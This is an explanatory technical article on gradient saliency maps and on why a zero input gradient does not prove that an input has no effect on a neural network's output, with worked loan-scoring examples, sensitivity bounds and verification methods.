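# Gradient saliency and the inference from a zero gradient to no influence

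## What an input gradient measures and what it would mean for an input to have no influence

Gradient saliency is a method for explaining the outputs of neural networks. It scores each part of a network's input by how much the output would change if that part changed by a tiny amount. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a prompt or the entries on a loan application. Researchers often draw the scores as a heat map over the input, called a saliency map. Gradient saliency is one of the attribution methods, which assign parts of an output, or responsibility for it, to inputs or to components inside the network.

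People mostly look at high saliency scores, but they also draw conclusions from low ones, and many take a score of zero as proof that the model does not use the input. That is sometimes correct, depending on the function the network computes and on what "use" means, since the word covers at least four different claims.

### A linear model in numbers

Take a lender that scores applications from three inputs: income and requested amount, both in thousands of dollars, and age in years.

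score = 1 + 0.2 × income − 0.1 × amount + 0 × age

A 50-year-old who earns 40 and asks for 30 gets 1 + 8 − 3 + 0 = 6. The partial derivative of the score with respect to one input is the rate at which the score changes when that input moves and the others stay put. For a function f and an input x with coordinates x₁ to xₙ:

∂f/∂xᵢ (x) = limit, as h goes to 0, of [f(x with h added to xᵢ) − f(x)] / h

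Here the input gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0), the list of partial derivatives for income, amount and age. Gradient saliency scores each input by the absolute value of its derivative, which gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the input's value, which gives 8, −3 and 0.

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the slope at one point gives the effect of a change of any size from any starting point. An extra 1 of income adds 0.2 to every applicant's score, and an extra 20 adds 4. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) treats this as a special case in which the coefficients are both the partial derivatives and the attribution. In a linear model, then, an input with a zero derivative has a zero coefficient and no influence on the output. If that input is age, it can go from 20 to 80 without changing anyone's score.

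Even in a linear model, a non-zero gradient may not show how much an input contributed to a particular output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, which correctly shows that the next dollar should go into x₂. But if the investor has put 100,000 into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, x₁ accounts for 105,000 of the final capital and x₂ for only 10,000. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same gap in a regression test, where plain gradients gave the linear inputs a score of about one throughout and so failed to show their effects on the individual prediction.

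### Where saliency maps come from

The name and standard recipe for gradient saliency come from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is highly non-linear, so they approximated the class score near a given image I₀ by its first-order Taylor expansion, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of the score at I₀. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w, or the largest such value across the colour channels. One backward pass computes the whole map. They used the maps to locate objects in photographs without location labels in training, with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the fully supervised winner.

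The approximation holds only near I₀, whereas the stated aim, influence on the score, has no such limit.

Researchers used gradients as explanations a little before saliency maps appeared. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient of a class probability to study which chemical groups make a compound mutagenic. Gradients suit this problem because chemists improve a compound by modifying it and want to know which modification matters. The gradients even reproduced a known exception, that one toxic group does not have its usual effect in steroids.

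Baehrens and colleagues also asked, "What can we do, if the derivative is zero?" They drew three clusters of points in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two, so that only the horizontal coordinate determines the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so the gradient is zero in every direction, including the horizontal one. They conceded that second derivatives, which can recover the horizontal direction in this example, do not help where the probability is flat.

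### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. Software finds the input gradient by multiplying the weights and the slopes of those functions along each path from input to output, then adding the products.

The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The slope is undefined at z = 0, where software usually uses 0 by convention. When a ReLU's weighted sum is negative, every path through it therefore contributes 0 to the gradient.

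The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 0.25. At z = 10 the slope has fallen to about 0.00005, though it never reaches zero. This flattening, where a function responds little or not at all to an input that affects it elsewhere, is called saturation.

A classifier or language model ends by computing a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that raises all logits equally therefore has a non-zero gradient for each logit but a zero gradient for each probability, so anyone who reports a zero gradient should say whether they differentiated a logit or a probability. Simonyan and colleagues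 used the logits because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Researchers take the gradient with respect to the embedding because a token itself cannot change by a tiny amount. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score a token by the length of the gradient vector of some output, such as the logit for a particular next word. A backward pass gives the scores for all tokens at once. In one of their examples it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. They describe the scores as local and linearized. This matters more in text than in images, because any real edit to text swaps one token for another and so moves the embedding by a finite distance.

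These models use attention to combine information from different positions. At each position, the network scores the relevance of every position available to it, applies softmax to the scores to get weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and outputs the weighted sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a vector computed from the information at one position. A token can affect the result through its own vector v and through the weights. Since the weights sum to one, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others.

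### Four ways to have no influence

Suppose the lender replaces the linear model with one that contains a single ReLU:

score = 1 + 0.2 × income − 0.1 × amount − 0.5 × ReLU(amount + age − 90)

This example is based on *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019), which describes a small credit network where age counts against people only when they ask for a lot of money. The lender approves scores of 3 or more and accepts applicants up to the age of 80. For the 50-year-old who earns 40 and asks for 30, amount plus age is 80, so the ReLU outputs zero and the score is 6 as before. Does the model use this applicant's age?

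One thing the question can mean is local sensitivity, the change in output under a vanishingly small change in the input. The claim that there is none at x reads:

∂f/∂xᵢ (x) = 0

The claim is true for this applicant because the ReLU is off and would stay off if the applicant were slightly older. The gradient measures the effect of such a small change in age.

Another meaning is finite effect, the change in output when a specific different value v takes the place of the input. Write x[i←v] for the input x with v in position i. No finite effect means:

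f(x) − f(x[i←v]) = 0

The answer depends on v. With an age of 58 the score stays at 6, but with an age of 70 the ReLU outputs 10, the score drops to 1, and the lender refuses the loan, so the finite effect is 5. *Fairness Testing* (2017) builds its method on such comparisons, for example changing the race in a defendant's record and checking whether the software's output changes. For language models, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the attribution of a token as the logit with the token present minus the logit with a stand-in for its absence. They argue that people who consult gradients usually want this finite quantity. They add that the model must have been trained on inputs containing such stand-ins, since otherwise the test measures its behaviour on input unlike any in its training data.

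Some attribution methods measure contribution relative to a reference input r. They divide the difference f(x) − f(r) among the inputs, as contributions R₁ to Rₙ, and the claim of no influence becomes:

Rᵢ(x, r) = 0, where R₁ + … + Rₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Several rules can make this division. A popular one, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in each input by its average partial derivative along the straight line from r to x. Let r be an 80-year-old with the same income who asks for 20 and scores 2. On the way from r to x, amount plus age falls from 100 to 80, so the ReLU is on for the first half and the derivative for age averages −0.25. Age changes by −30 and so contributes 7.5. The amount contributes −3.5, and the two contributions add up to the difference of 4. If r is instead a 30-year-old who asks for 20, the ReLU is off the whole way and age contributes zero.

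The strongest claim is noninterference:

f(x[i←v]) = f(x) for every input x and every value v

The term "noninterference" comes from computer security. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, defines one domain as noninterfering with another if no action by the first can influence the outputs later visible to the second. Age fails this test in the loan model, since a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old who are otherwise identical get different scores. If we consider only requests of 10 or less, age passes, because no permitted age can switch the ReLU on.

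Urban and colleagues give a version of this property for classifiers, in which an input is "unused" if every decision remains possible under every value of it, with the other inputs fixed. Checking this can take a lot of computation because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, but their method avoids most of them. In their example, with loan amounts scaled from 0 to 1, the method proved that age has no effect on decisions for amounts up to 0.5 and found that age changes decisions for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. It did not analyse amounts above 0.75. They also warn that a network can use a postcode as a proxy for age, so showing that the age field alone has no effect would not settle whether the lender disadvantages older people.

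### The inference, and the price of getting it wrong

The inference goes from ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0 at one particular input x to one of three conclusions: that replacing xᵢ with a given value would not change the output, that xᵢ contributed nothing relative to some reference, or that noninterference holds. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* comes close to the first conclusion when it describes plain gradients as showing whether the prediction would be different if a pixel were different, which is accurate for tiny changes.

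A zero gradient can seem to show that an input has no influence because of how gradients are used to estimate changes in the output. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) explains that estimating the change in the output requires multiplying a local score by the change in the input. If the derivative is zero, the estimate is zero for a change of any size. For the loan applicant, moving the age from 50 to 70 gives an estimate of 20 × 0 = 0, but the output actually drops by 5.

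A gradient can also be zero because of the output chosen. Liu and colleagues consider measuring how far a language model's prediction moves from its original prediction, using a standard distance between probability distributions. That distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero for every token in every prompt, even though prompts do influence the prediction.

If noninterference holds, all the other quantities are zero too, so a single correctly computed non-zero derivative is enough to refute it.

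How much a false zero matters depends on who is reading it. An engineer debugging a misclassified image looks at the highest-scoring pixels, changes something and runs the model again. If the map missed the real cause, the image is still misclassified and the engineer keeps looking. An auditor, however, may treat the zero as the finding and report that age plays no part in the lender's decisions. After that, nobody has much reason to run the test that would show otherwise, and the applicants harmed by the mistake never see the report. A false alarm would do much less harm, since a few reruns with different ages would expose it.

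Taking gradients at more inputs may not help either. Suppose the auditor computes the derivative with respect to age for a thousand past applications, and amount plus age is below 90 in all of them. All thousand derivatives are zero, and each correctly measures local sensitivity, but the 70-year-old who earns 40 and asks for 30 still does not get the loan.

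## When a zero gradient proves that an input has no effect

The auditor in the loan example had a thousand correct zero gradients but still reached a false conclusion. A sound conclusion requires either a limit on how quickly the gradient can change or zero gradients at all the other inputs that matter. This section starts with what a single zero gradient can prove and ends with proofs that cover every input in a region.

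### A zero at one point

Taylor's theorem limits how far a function can stray from its tangent line. Suppose input i moves by h, and the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ changes at a rate of at most K along the way. K is called the curvature bound. If the slope at x is zero, then

|f(x with h added to xᵢ) − f(x)| ≤ K h² / 2

Suppose a model outputs a probability and K = 4. Where the gradient is zero, a step of 0.1 can change the output by at most 4 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.02, so a zero gradient is good evidence that small steps have little effect. For a step of 1 the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

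No theorem can prove that an input x has no effect from only a curvature bound of 4 and zero gradients at x = 0 and x = 1. Suppose the probability is 2x² for x between 0 and 0.5, and 1 − 2(1 − x)² for x between 0.5 and 1. The curvature never exceeds 4 and the gradient is zero at both ends, yet the probability rises from 0 to 1.

Networks can have more curvature than this. The curvature of the sigmoid of 10x, for example, reaches about 9.6. A ReLU has no curvature bound because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so for ReLU networks the useful quantity is the distance to the nearest jump. For the 50-year-old who asks for 30, the sum inside the ReLU is −10 and each year of age adds 1, so the gradient stays zero for the next ten years of age and then becomes nonzero. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) applies the same idea to a planning method whose derivatives are exactly zero for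 some inputs at some points. It divides the gap between each value and its threshold by twice a bound on how fast the values can change, and uses the smallest result as a radius within which the pattern of zeros cannot change.

### Zeros all the way to the replacement value

The effect of replacing xᵢ with v is the sum of the slopes along the way:

f(x[i←v]) − f(x) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x[i←t]) dt, for t from xᵢ to v

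If the slope is zero at every value between the original and the replacement, the replacement has no effect, however far apart the two values are. Changing the loan applicant's age from 50 to 58 therefore has no effect, but changing it from 50 to 70 lowers the output by 5, because the slope is −0.5 over the ten years from 60 to 70.

So if replacing an input value changes the output, the slope must be nonzero somewhere on the path between the two values. For example, if the output changes by 5 between ages 50 and 70, the slope must be at least 0.25 in size at some age in between. In a ReLU network, software can check the whole path exactly, because the slope changes only at a finite number of points. But the result covers only one applicant and one replacement value, so it may not hold for someone of the same age who asks for 50.

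### Zeros throughout a region

Age has no effect within a region of inputs if the slope with respect to age is zero at every point in the region and the region contains the whole line between any two of its inputs that differ only in age. A box, such as all ages from 20 to 80 combined with all amounts up to 10, contains all such lines.

If the slopes with respect to all inputs are zero, the region only needs to be connected, meaning that one can travel between any two of its points without leaving it. That is not enough if we know only that one slope is zero. Suppose a lender makes loans of up to 10 to anyone aged 20 to 80, but larger loans only to people under 40 or over 60. Age does not affect the score, except that on the larger loans everyone over 60 loses 0.01 × (amount − 10)² points. The accepted applications form a connected region, and the slope with respect to age is zero for all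 of them. But on a loan of 30, a 70-year-old scores 4 points less than a 30-year-old. The line between these two applications passes through ages 40 to 60, at which the lender does not make loans of 30.

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give a simpler case in which an input takes values only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A function can be 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, with zero slope at every value the input takes. Many inputs in practice have similar gaps between their possible values. For example, a yes-or-no field coded as 0 or 1 has no valid values in between, so zero slopes at the two valid values do not prove that switching from one to the other has no effect.

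### Zeros almost everywhere

"Almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of inputs with no length, area or volume, such as a few isolated points. A gradient that is zero almost everywhere doesn't prove that an input has no effect on a step function. For example, the lender's decision jumps from "refuse" to "approve" at a score of 3, but its slope is zero at every other score.

If a function is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed constant times the change in its input, then a gradient that is zero almost everywhere proves that the input has no effect. Networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs are Lipschitz, so the argument holds despite the isolated points where a ReLU switches on and the gradient may be undefined.

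Continuity alone is not enough for the argument. Roustant and colleagues mention the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining intervals, and continues in this way. The flat parts have a total length of 1, so the function does all its rising on a set of length 0. The argument requires a function whose changes equal the integral of its slope, and every Lipschitz function has that property.

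### From average slopes to variance

Engineers who run slow simulations of dams or power stations want to know which inputs they can ignore, and they have a version of this argument with numbers in it. Draw all the inputs at random, then redraw only input i. Half the average squared change in the output is the variance due to input i, including whatever it does in combination with other inputs:

Vᵢ = ½ × average of [f(x) − f(x[i←v])]²

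Divided by the total variance of the output, this is the total Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Sobol and Kucherenko proved that for independent inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1,

Vᵢ ≤ (1/π²) × average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The average on the right is a derivative-based sensitivity measure. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) states the result for functions with continuous derivatives. Roustant and colleagues work with a wider class of functions, those whose changes equal the integral of their slope, which includes ReLU networks. They also replace 1/π² with other constants for other input distributions. No constant makes the inequality hold when the input's range has a gap.

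Suppose applicants earn 40 and ask for 30, their ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and age is rescaled so that 20 becomes 0 and 80 becomes 1. The slope is −30 for the oldest third and zero for everyone else. The average squared slope is 300, so the variance due to age is at most about 30, and its actual value is about 8.

If the average squared slope is zero, the variance due to the input is also zero, so a continuous function cannot depend on that input anywhere in the range. A small average still puts an upper bound on that variance, and Roustant and colleagues suggest dropping an input when the bound falls below, say, 5% of the total variance. This is a good use of gradients, and it takes little computation. According to Kucherenko and Song, computing all the derivatives at a point takes no more computation than six runs of the model.

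The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a large value does not show that an input has a large effect. For example, the function 0.01 × sin(200πx) stays between −0.01 and 0.01 and has a variance of 0.00005, but its slopes are so steep that the bound is 2. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, therefore recommend treating small values as a sign that an input is unimportant, and warn that for highly non-linear models a ranking by slopes can differ greatly from a ranking by variance. The inequality also assumes that the inputs are independent, but real applicants' ages and incomes are correlated.

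### Why a sample of zeros is weak evidence

Nobody can compute the average slope over every input, so people estimate it. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives the standard estimate, which is the mean of the squared derivatives at M random inputs.

Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 within a stretch that fills 0.001 of the input's range, and is flat elsewhere. The slope in that stretch is 1,000, so the true average squared slope is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. The chance that 100 random samples all miss the stretch is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they do, the estimate and the standard error computed from the same samples are both zero. If exactly one sample lands in the stretch, the estimate is 10,000. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs about 3,000 samples. Comparing the outputs at two random input values would take far fewer samples here.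 If the climb is in the middle of the range, the two values land on opposite sides of it about half the time.

A sample of zero gradients can show that an input has little effect if a Lipschitz constant, which limits the size of the slope, is also known. Suppose an input has a range of length 1, and 3,000 random values of it all give a zero slope with the other inputs fixed. Then, with 95% confidence, the slope is non-zero on at most about 0.001 of the range. If the slope also never exceeds 10 in size, then with the same confidence the output can change by at most about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 across the range. Without the limit on the slope, the same sample is compatible with a change of any size.

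A small enough constant is hard to get for a real network. Developers can train a network to have one, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss of accuracy.

### Why replacing a token is a finite step

Any edit to a text moves an embedding by a finite distance, which can be large even when each coordinate changes only slightly. An embedding in the smallest GPT-2 language model has 768 numbers. If two embeddings differ by 0.1 in each number, they are about 2.8 apart. With a curvature bound of 4 in every direction, the Taylor bound on the change in a logit is about 15, compared with 0.02 when only one coordinate moves by 0.1.

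A zero gradient at every point on the line between two tokens' embeddings would prove that swapping one token for the other has no effect. But almost every vector on that line corresponds to no token, and the model may respond to those vectors in ways that never matter for real text. For one position in one prompt, it is simpler to try every token in the vocabulary. Trying every prompt is infeasible because the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that a verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside it, may in the worst case have to run it on all of them.

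### Where a zero comes from

If no chain of operations leads from an input to the output, the derivative is zero at every point, whatever the weights are. This structural zero proves, without any sampling, that the input has no effect on the output. A common source is the attention mask in models that generate text from left to right, which keeps later tokens from affecting earlier positions. For example, the logits at the fifth position have a zero gradient with respect to the eighth token in every text.

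A mask prevents a token from influencing the output only if it blocks every path between them. If the last position can't attend to the third token but the fourth position can, information about the third token can still reach the last position through the fourth in the next layer.

Software can find structural zeros automatically. Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, do this to speed up the calculation of large tables of derivatives. Their program attaches to each intermediate value the set of inputs on which it may depend, and merges the sets whenever an operation combines two values. In its global mode, it assumes that either argument of a maximum may matter, so it treats a ReLU as always open, and the result holds for all inputs. In its local mode, it uses the actual values to drop inputs behind a closed ReLU. This gives more zeros, but they hold only for the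 current input. For the 50-year-old who asks for 30, only the local mode would report that age has no effect on the score.

The global mode errs on the side of including too many inputs. For example, it misses cancellations, so it would list age as a possible influence on age − age. Rounding is an exception, which matters if such a program is reused to prove noninterference. Hill and Dalle treat functions that round a number up, down or to the nearest integer as having zero derivative, which is correct for their purpose. But a lender that rounds age to the nearest decade before scoring still uses age, and the program would leave age out of the set of possible influences. To prove noninterference, a program has to track dependence instead of derivatives.

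Rounding can also make a computed gradient zero. At z = 20 the sigmoid is about 0.000000002 short of 1. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent a number that close to 1, so it rounds the value to exactly 1. The usual formula for the slope, s × (1 − s), then gives exactly 0, although the true slope is tiny but positive.

### Proving noninterference over a region

When the network's connections leave a path from the input to the output, the remaining option is to reason about all the inputs in a region at once, as formal verification does. Its simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. This method gives each input a lowest and a highest value. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every input with a positive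 weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value, then applies the ReLU to both ends and goes on to the next layer.

For loans of 0 to 10 and ages of 20 to 80, the sum amount + age − 90 lies between −70 and 0. The ReLU therefore outputs zero throughout, which proves noninterference for that box. If loans go up to 30, the interval runs from −70 to 20, and the proof correctly fails because the ReLU's output varies within the larger box.

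Interval arithmetic can also fail to prove a property that holds, because it doesn't track whether two quantities depend on the same input. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be y₁ + y₂. The output equals 2x₁, so x₂ has no effect. If x₁ is fixed at 0 and x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, then y₁ and y₂ each range from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic puts the output between −2 and 2 even though it is always 0. These errors build up from layer to layer. CROWN, a tighter method, expresses its bounds as linear functions of the original inputs and gives exact bounds for this example.

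These methods never prove a false claim, but they often end without an answer. Complete verifiers continue by splitting the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off. They repeat this until every case is settled, which in the worst case means checking every pattern of on and off ReLUs.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows how to check noninterference with such a verifier. The verifier takes two copies of the network, with the same values for the inputs that may matter and separate values for the input that should not, and checks whether their outputs can ever differ. Wurm also proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula can never be true,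 and reaches 1 at some input if it can. If a formula with 30 variables is true for exactly one combination of values, the network's output is non-zero on less than a billionth of the range of inputs. Gradients taken at random inputs would almost certainly all be zero, and finding a non-zero one amounts to solving the formula.

Real networks are usually easier to verify than this, but size is still a problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes of memory on one processor to run CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe current benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters and allows changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Another uses vision transformers, which rely on attention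 as language models do. Its organisers cut the networks to two or three layers, replaced the normalization with a simpler kind, allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255, and gave the verifiers 100 seconds per image. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends at least as much on the operations in the network and the size of the region.

The regions are even smaller for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about single inputs to neighbourhoods around those inputs, in models about the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. In BERT-tiny, even a ball of radius 0.002 was too large for the bounds to distinguish two attention heads, although they could distinguish them over a region fitted to a set of paraphrases.

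Exact noninterference may also be more than anyone needs. Wurm notes that a trained network will fail the test if the forbidden input correlates with anything in the training data, typically by a margin too small to matter. A proven limit on the size of the effect is more useful. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) computed such limits over all pairs of similar people, mainly for networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units. These networks were trained without sensitive features such as race and gender, so those features had structural zeros, but the remaining features still carried information about them. For people at a distance of 0.25 on the paper's measures of similarity, the limit on the difference in output was above 0.5 for every network, and a difference that large is enough to put two similar people in different classes.

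Finally, many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules on counterexamples for this reason, and they concede that results in borderline cases can still depend on software details. Exact equality is especially sensitive to rounding. In real arithmetic, (0.1 + age) − age does not depend on age, and a verifier would correctly prove this. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the same expression gives about 0.1000000000000014 for a 50-year-old and 0.0999999999999943 for a 70-year-old.

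## Flat regions, steps and cancelling paths

Ordinary parts of a network produce false zeros, even without rounding errors or unusual weights. The examples below use functions of only one or two inputs to show how. Each breaks at least one condition of the proofs in the last section: that the slope stays zero all the way to the replacement value, that it stays zero whatever the other inputs are, or that the output has no jumps.

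### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a zero gradient at x = 2, because the ReLU's input is −1 and the ReLU is off. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. Replacing 2 with 1.5 or 3 therefore changes nothing, as the zero gradient suggests, but replacing it with 0 lowers the output by 1, because the path from 2 to 0 crosses the region where the slope is 1.

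*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smooth version, 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. The gradient there is about 0.034, although moving x from 0 to 1 changed the output by 0.993. A linear estimate of the effect of returning x to 0 is therefore too small by a factor of about 29. The gradient of this function never reaches zero, but anyone who discards inputs with a gradient below 0.05 would discard this one. The curvature bound shows that the linear estimate may be far off, because the curvature reaches 25 at x = 0 and the error over a step of 1 could therefore be as large as 12.5.

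One can also defend the zero at x = 2. Near that point the first function is the constant 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that the credit belongs to the constants in the network. Their method scores those constants as well as the inputs. Here it gives 1 to the constant outside the ReLU, and 0 to the constant inside it and to x. They also prove that a saliency map with one number per input cannot, in general, have both of two desirable properties: the map depends only on the linear piece of the function on which the input lies, and the output can be recovered from the map and the input. This is because a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, while the map has only D numbers. The plain gradient has the first property, and methods that compare the input with a reference have the second. So a method that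 gives x some credit at x = 2 cannot purely describe what the function does there.

### The Inception measurement of 2016

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured how common saturation was in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan took 30 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scaled each image's pixel values by a factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). At each step they recorded the probability of the highest-scoring class. This probability levelled off for all 30 images, and for most of them it did so by the time the factor reached about 0.2. It levelled off even for images whose final probability was well below 1.

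The logits flattened too, so softmax was not the only cause. The activations of the hidden layers also levelled off well before the image reached full brightness.

One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 0.9966, and most of the high gradients in the new image still lay outside the camera. They hypothesised that the gradients of important features are large early in training and fade once the network has learned those features well. By then a typical input is far from the boundary between classes.

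They found the same pattern in a language model of the time, an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They scaled the embeddings of ten words in each of 20 passages, and nearly all the curves were flat by the time the embeddings reached full strength. In one sentence the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 right after "more", but the gradient score of "more" was −0.0009.

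Dimming changes all the pixels together, so a flat curve shows only that the gradients, each multiplied by its pixel's value, add up to about zero. This can happen when large positive and negative gradients cancel. For the camera, Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the average size of the gradients, which was nearly zero at high brightness, so cancellation doesn't explain the flat curve there. A network that recognises objects in poor light should also produce flat curves, and they say that some robustness to brightness is to be expected. In a third network, which predicts whether molecules bind to a target, the flat part covered only the last tenth of the scale. The measurement shows that an accurate network can be flat around many of its inputs, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a current model.

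### Inputs that can stand in for each other

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input. They motivated it with a network of two inputs:

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

At a = b = 1 the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 raises the sum to 0 and leaves the output at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

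In this example the slope with respect to a is zero all the way from 1 to 0, so removing a alone has no effect, as the zero gradient suggests. But a can affect the output in other contexts. If b is 0, the output equals a for any a between 0 and 1.

Running the model again without a also shows no effect, so it does not expose the problem. Suppose a lender collects both age and date of birth, and the model needs only one of them. An auditor could remove each field in turn, see no change either time, and conclude that neither has any influence. To detect the influence, the auditor would have to remove both at once, but in general nobody knows in advance which inputs to remove together, and twenty inputs form more than a million groups. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, which stays recognisable if any single pixel is removed but not if all the pixels of a wheel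 are.

Agreement between gradients and single removals is therefore weak evidence about redundant inputs. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compared several scores for the filters of an image network, which are groups of hidden units that respond to the same pattern across the image. They removed filters one at a time on 100 images and measured the drop in the logit. The gradient multiplied by the activation had a correlation of 0.92 with that drop, compared with 0.79 for the more elaborate score they proposed. The gradient thus predicted single removals well with little computation. But Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient in larger steps, which favours the gradient. They also tested only the ten filters that each score ranked highest, so the result is weak evidence about filters with scores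 near zero.

### Units that matter because they are off

A ReLU that is off passes no gradient, but the fact that it is off may be the reason for the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe a small network that outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0. When both inputs are −1, it outputs 0.1 and both gradients are zero. The following function fits their numbers:

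f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 + 0.2 × ReLU(2 + x₁ + 2x₂)

With both inputs at 0, the ReLU outputs 2 and adds 0.4 to the network's output. With both at −1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1 and it adds nothing. Moving both inputs from 0 to −1 therefore lowers the output by 0.4 by switching the ReLU off. Raising x₂ alone from −1 to 0 raises the output to 0.3, because the ReLU switches on when x₂ passes −0.5 and the slope is nonzero from there on. Raising x₁ alone from −1 to 0 has no effect.

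Similarly, in the loan model, the ReLU that penalises age is off for most applicants, which is partly why their scores are high.

A gradient-based score can be as misleading just after a ReLU switches on as it is while the ReLU is off. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider ReLU(x − 10). Increasing x from 9.99 to 10.01 changes the gradient from 0 to 1, so the gradient multiplied by the input jumps from 0 to 10.01, about a thousand times the output of 0.01.

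Sigmoid gates cause a similar problem. An LSTM uses them to control what enters and leaves its memory, by multiplying a stored value by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the stored value is 3 and the gate is σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid and z = 10. The output is almost exactly 3, and its slope with respect to z is about 0.00014. Changing z to −10 closes the gate and reduces the output to about 0.00014. The inputs that determine z therefore control whether the value passes, but their gradients through the gate are close to zero when it is fully open or fully closed.

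### Thresholds, rounding and routing

In the examples so far, computing the gradient at enough points would eventually reveal a nonzero slope. When a function makes a hard choice, there may be no nonzero slope anywhere. Rounding to the nearest integer turns 2.4 into 2 and 2.6 into 3, but the slope between those inputs is zero everywhere except at 2.5, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Rounding therefore fails the condition against jumps, as does the lender's cut-off at a score of 3.

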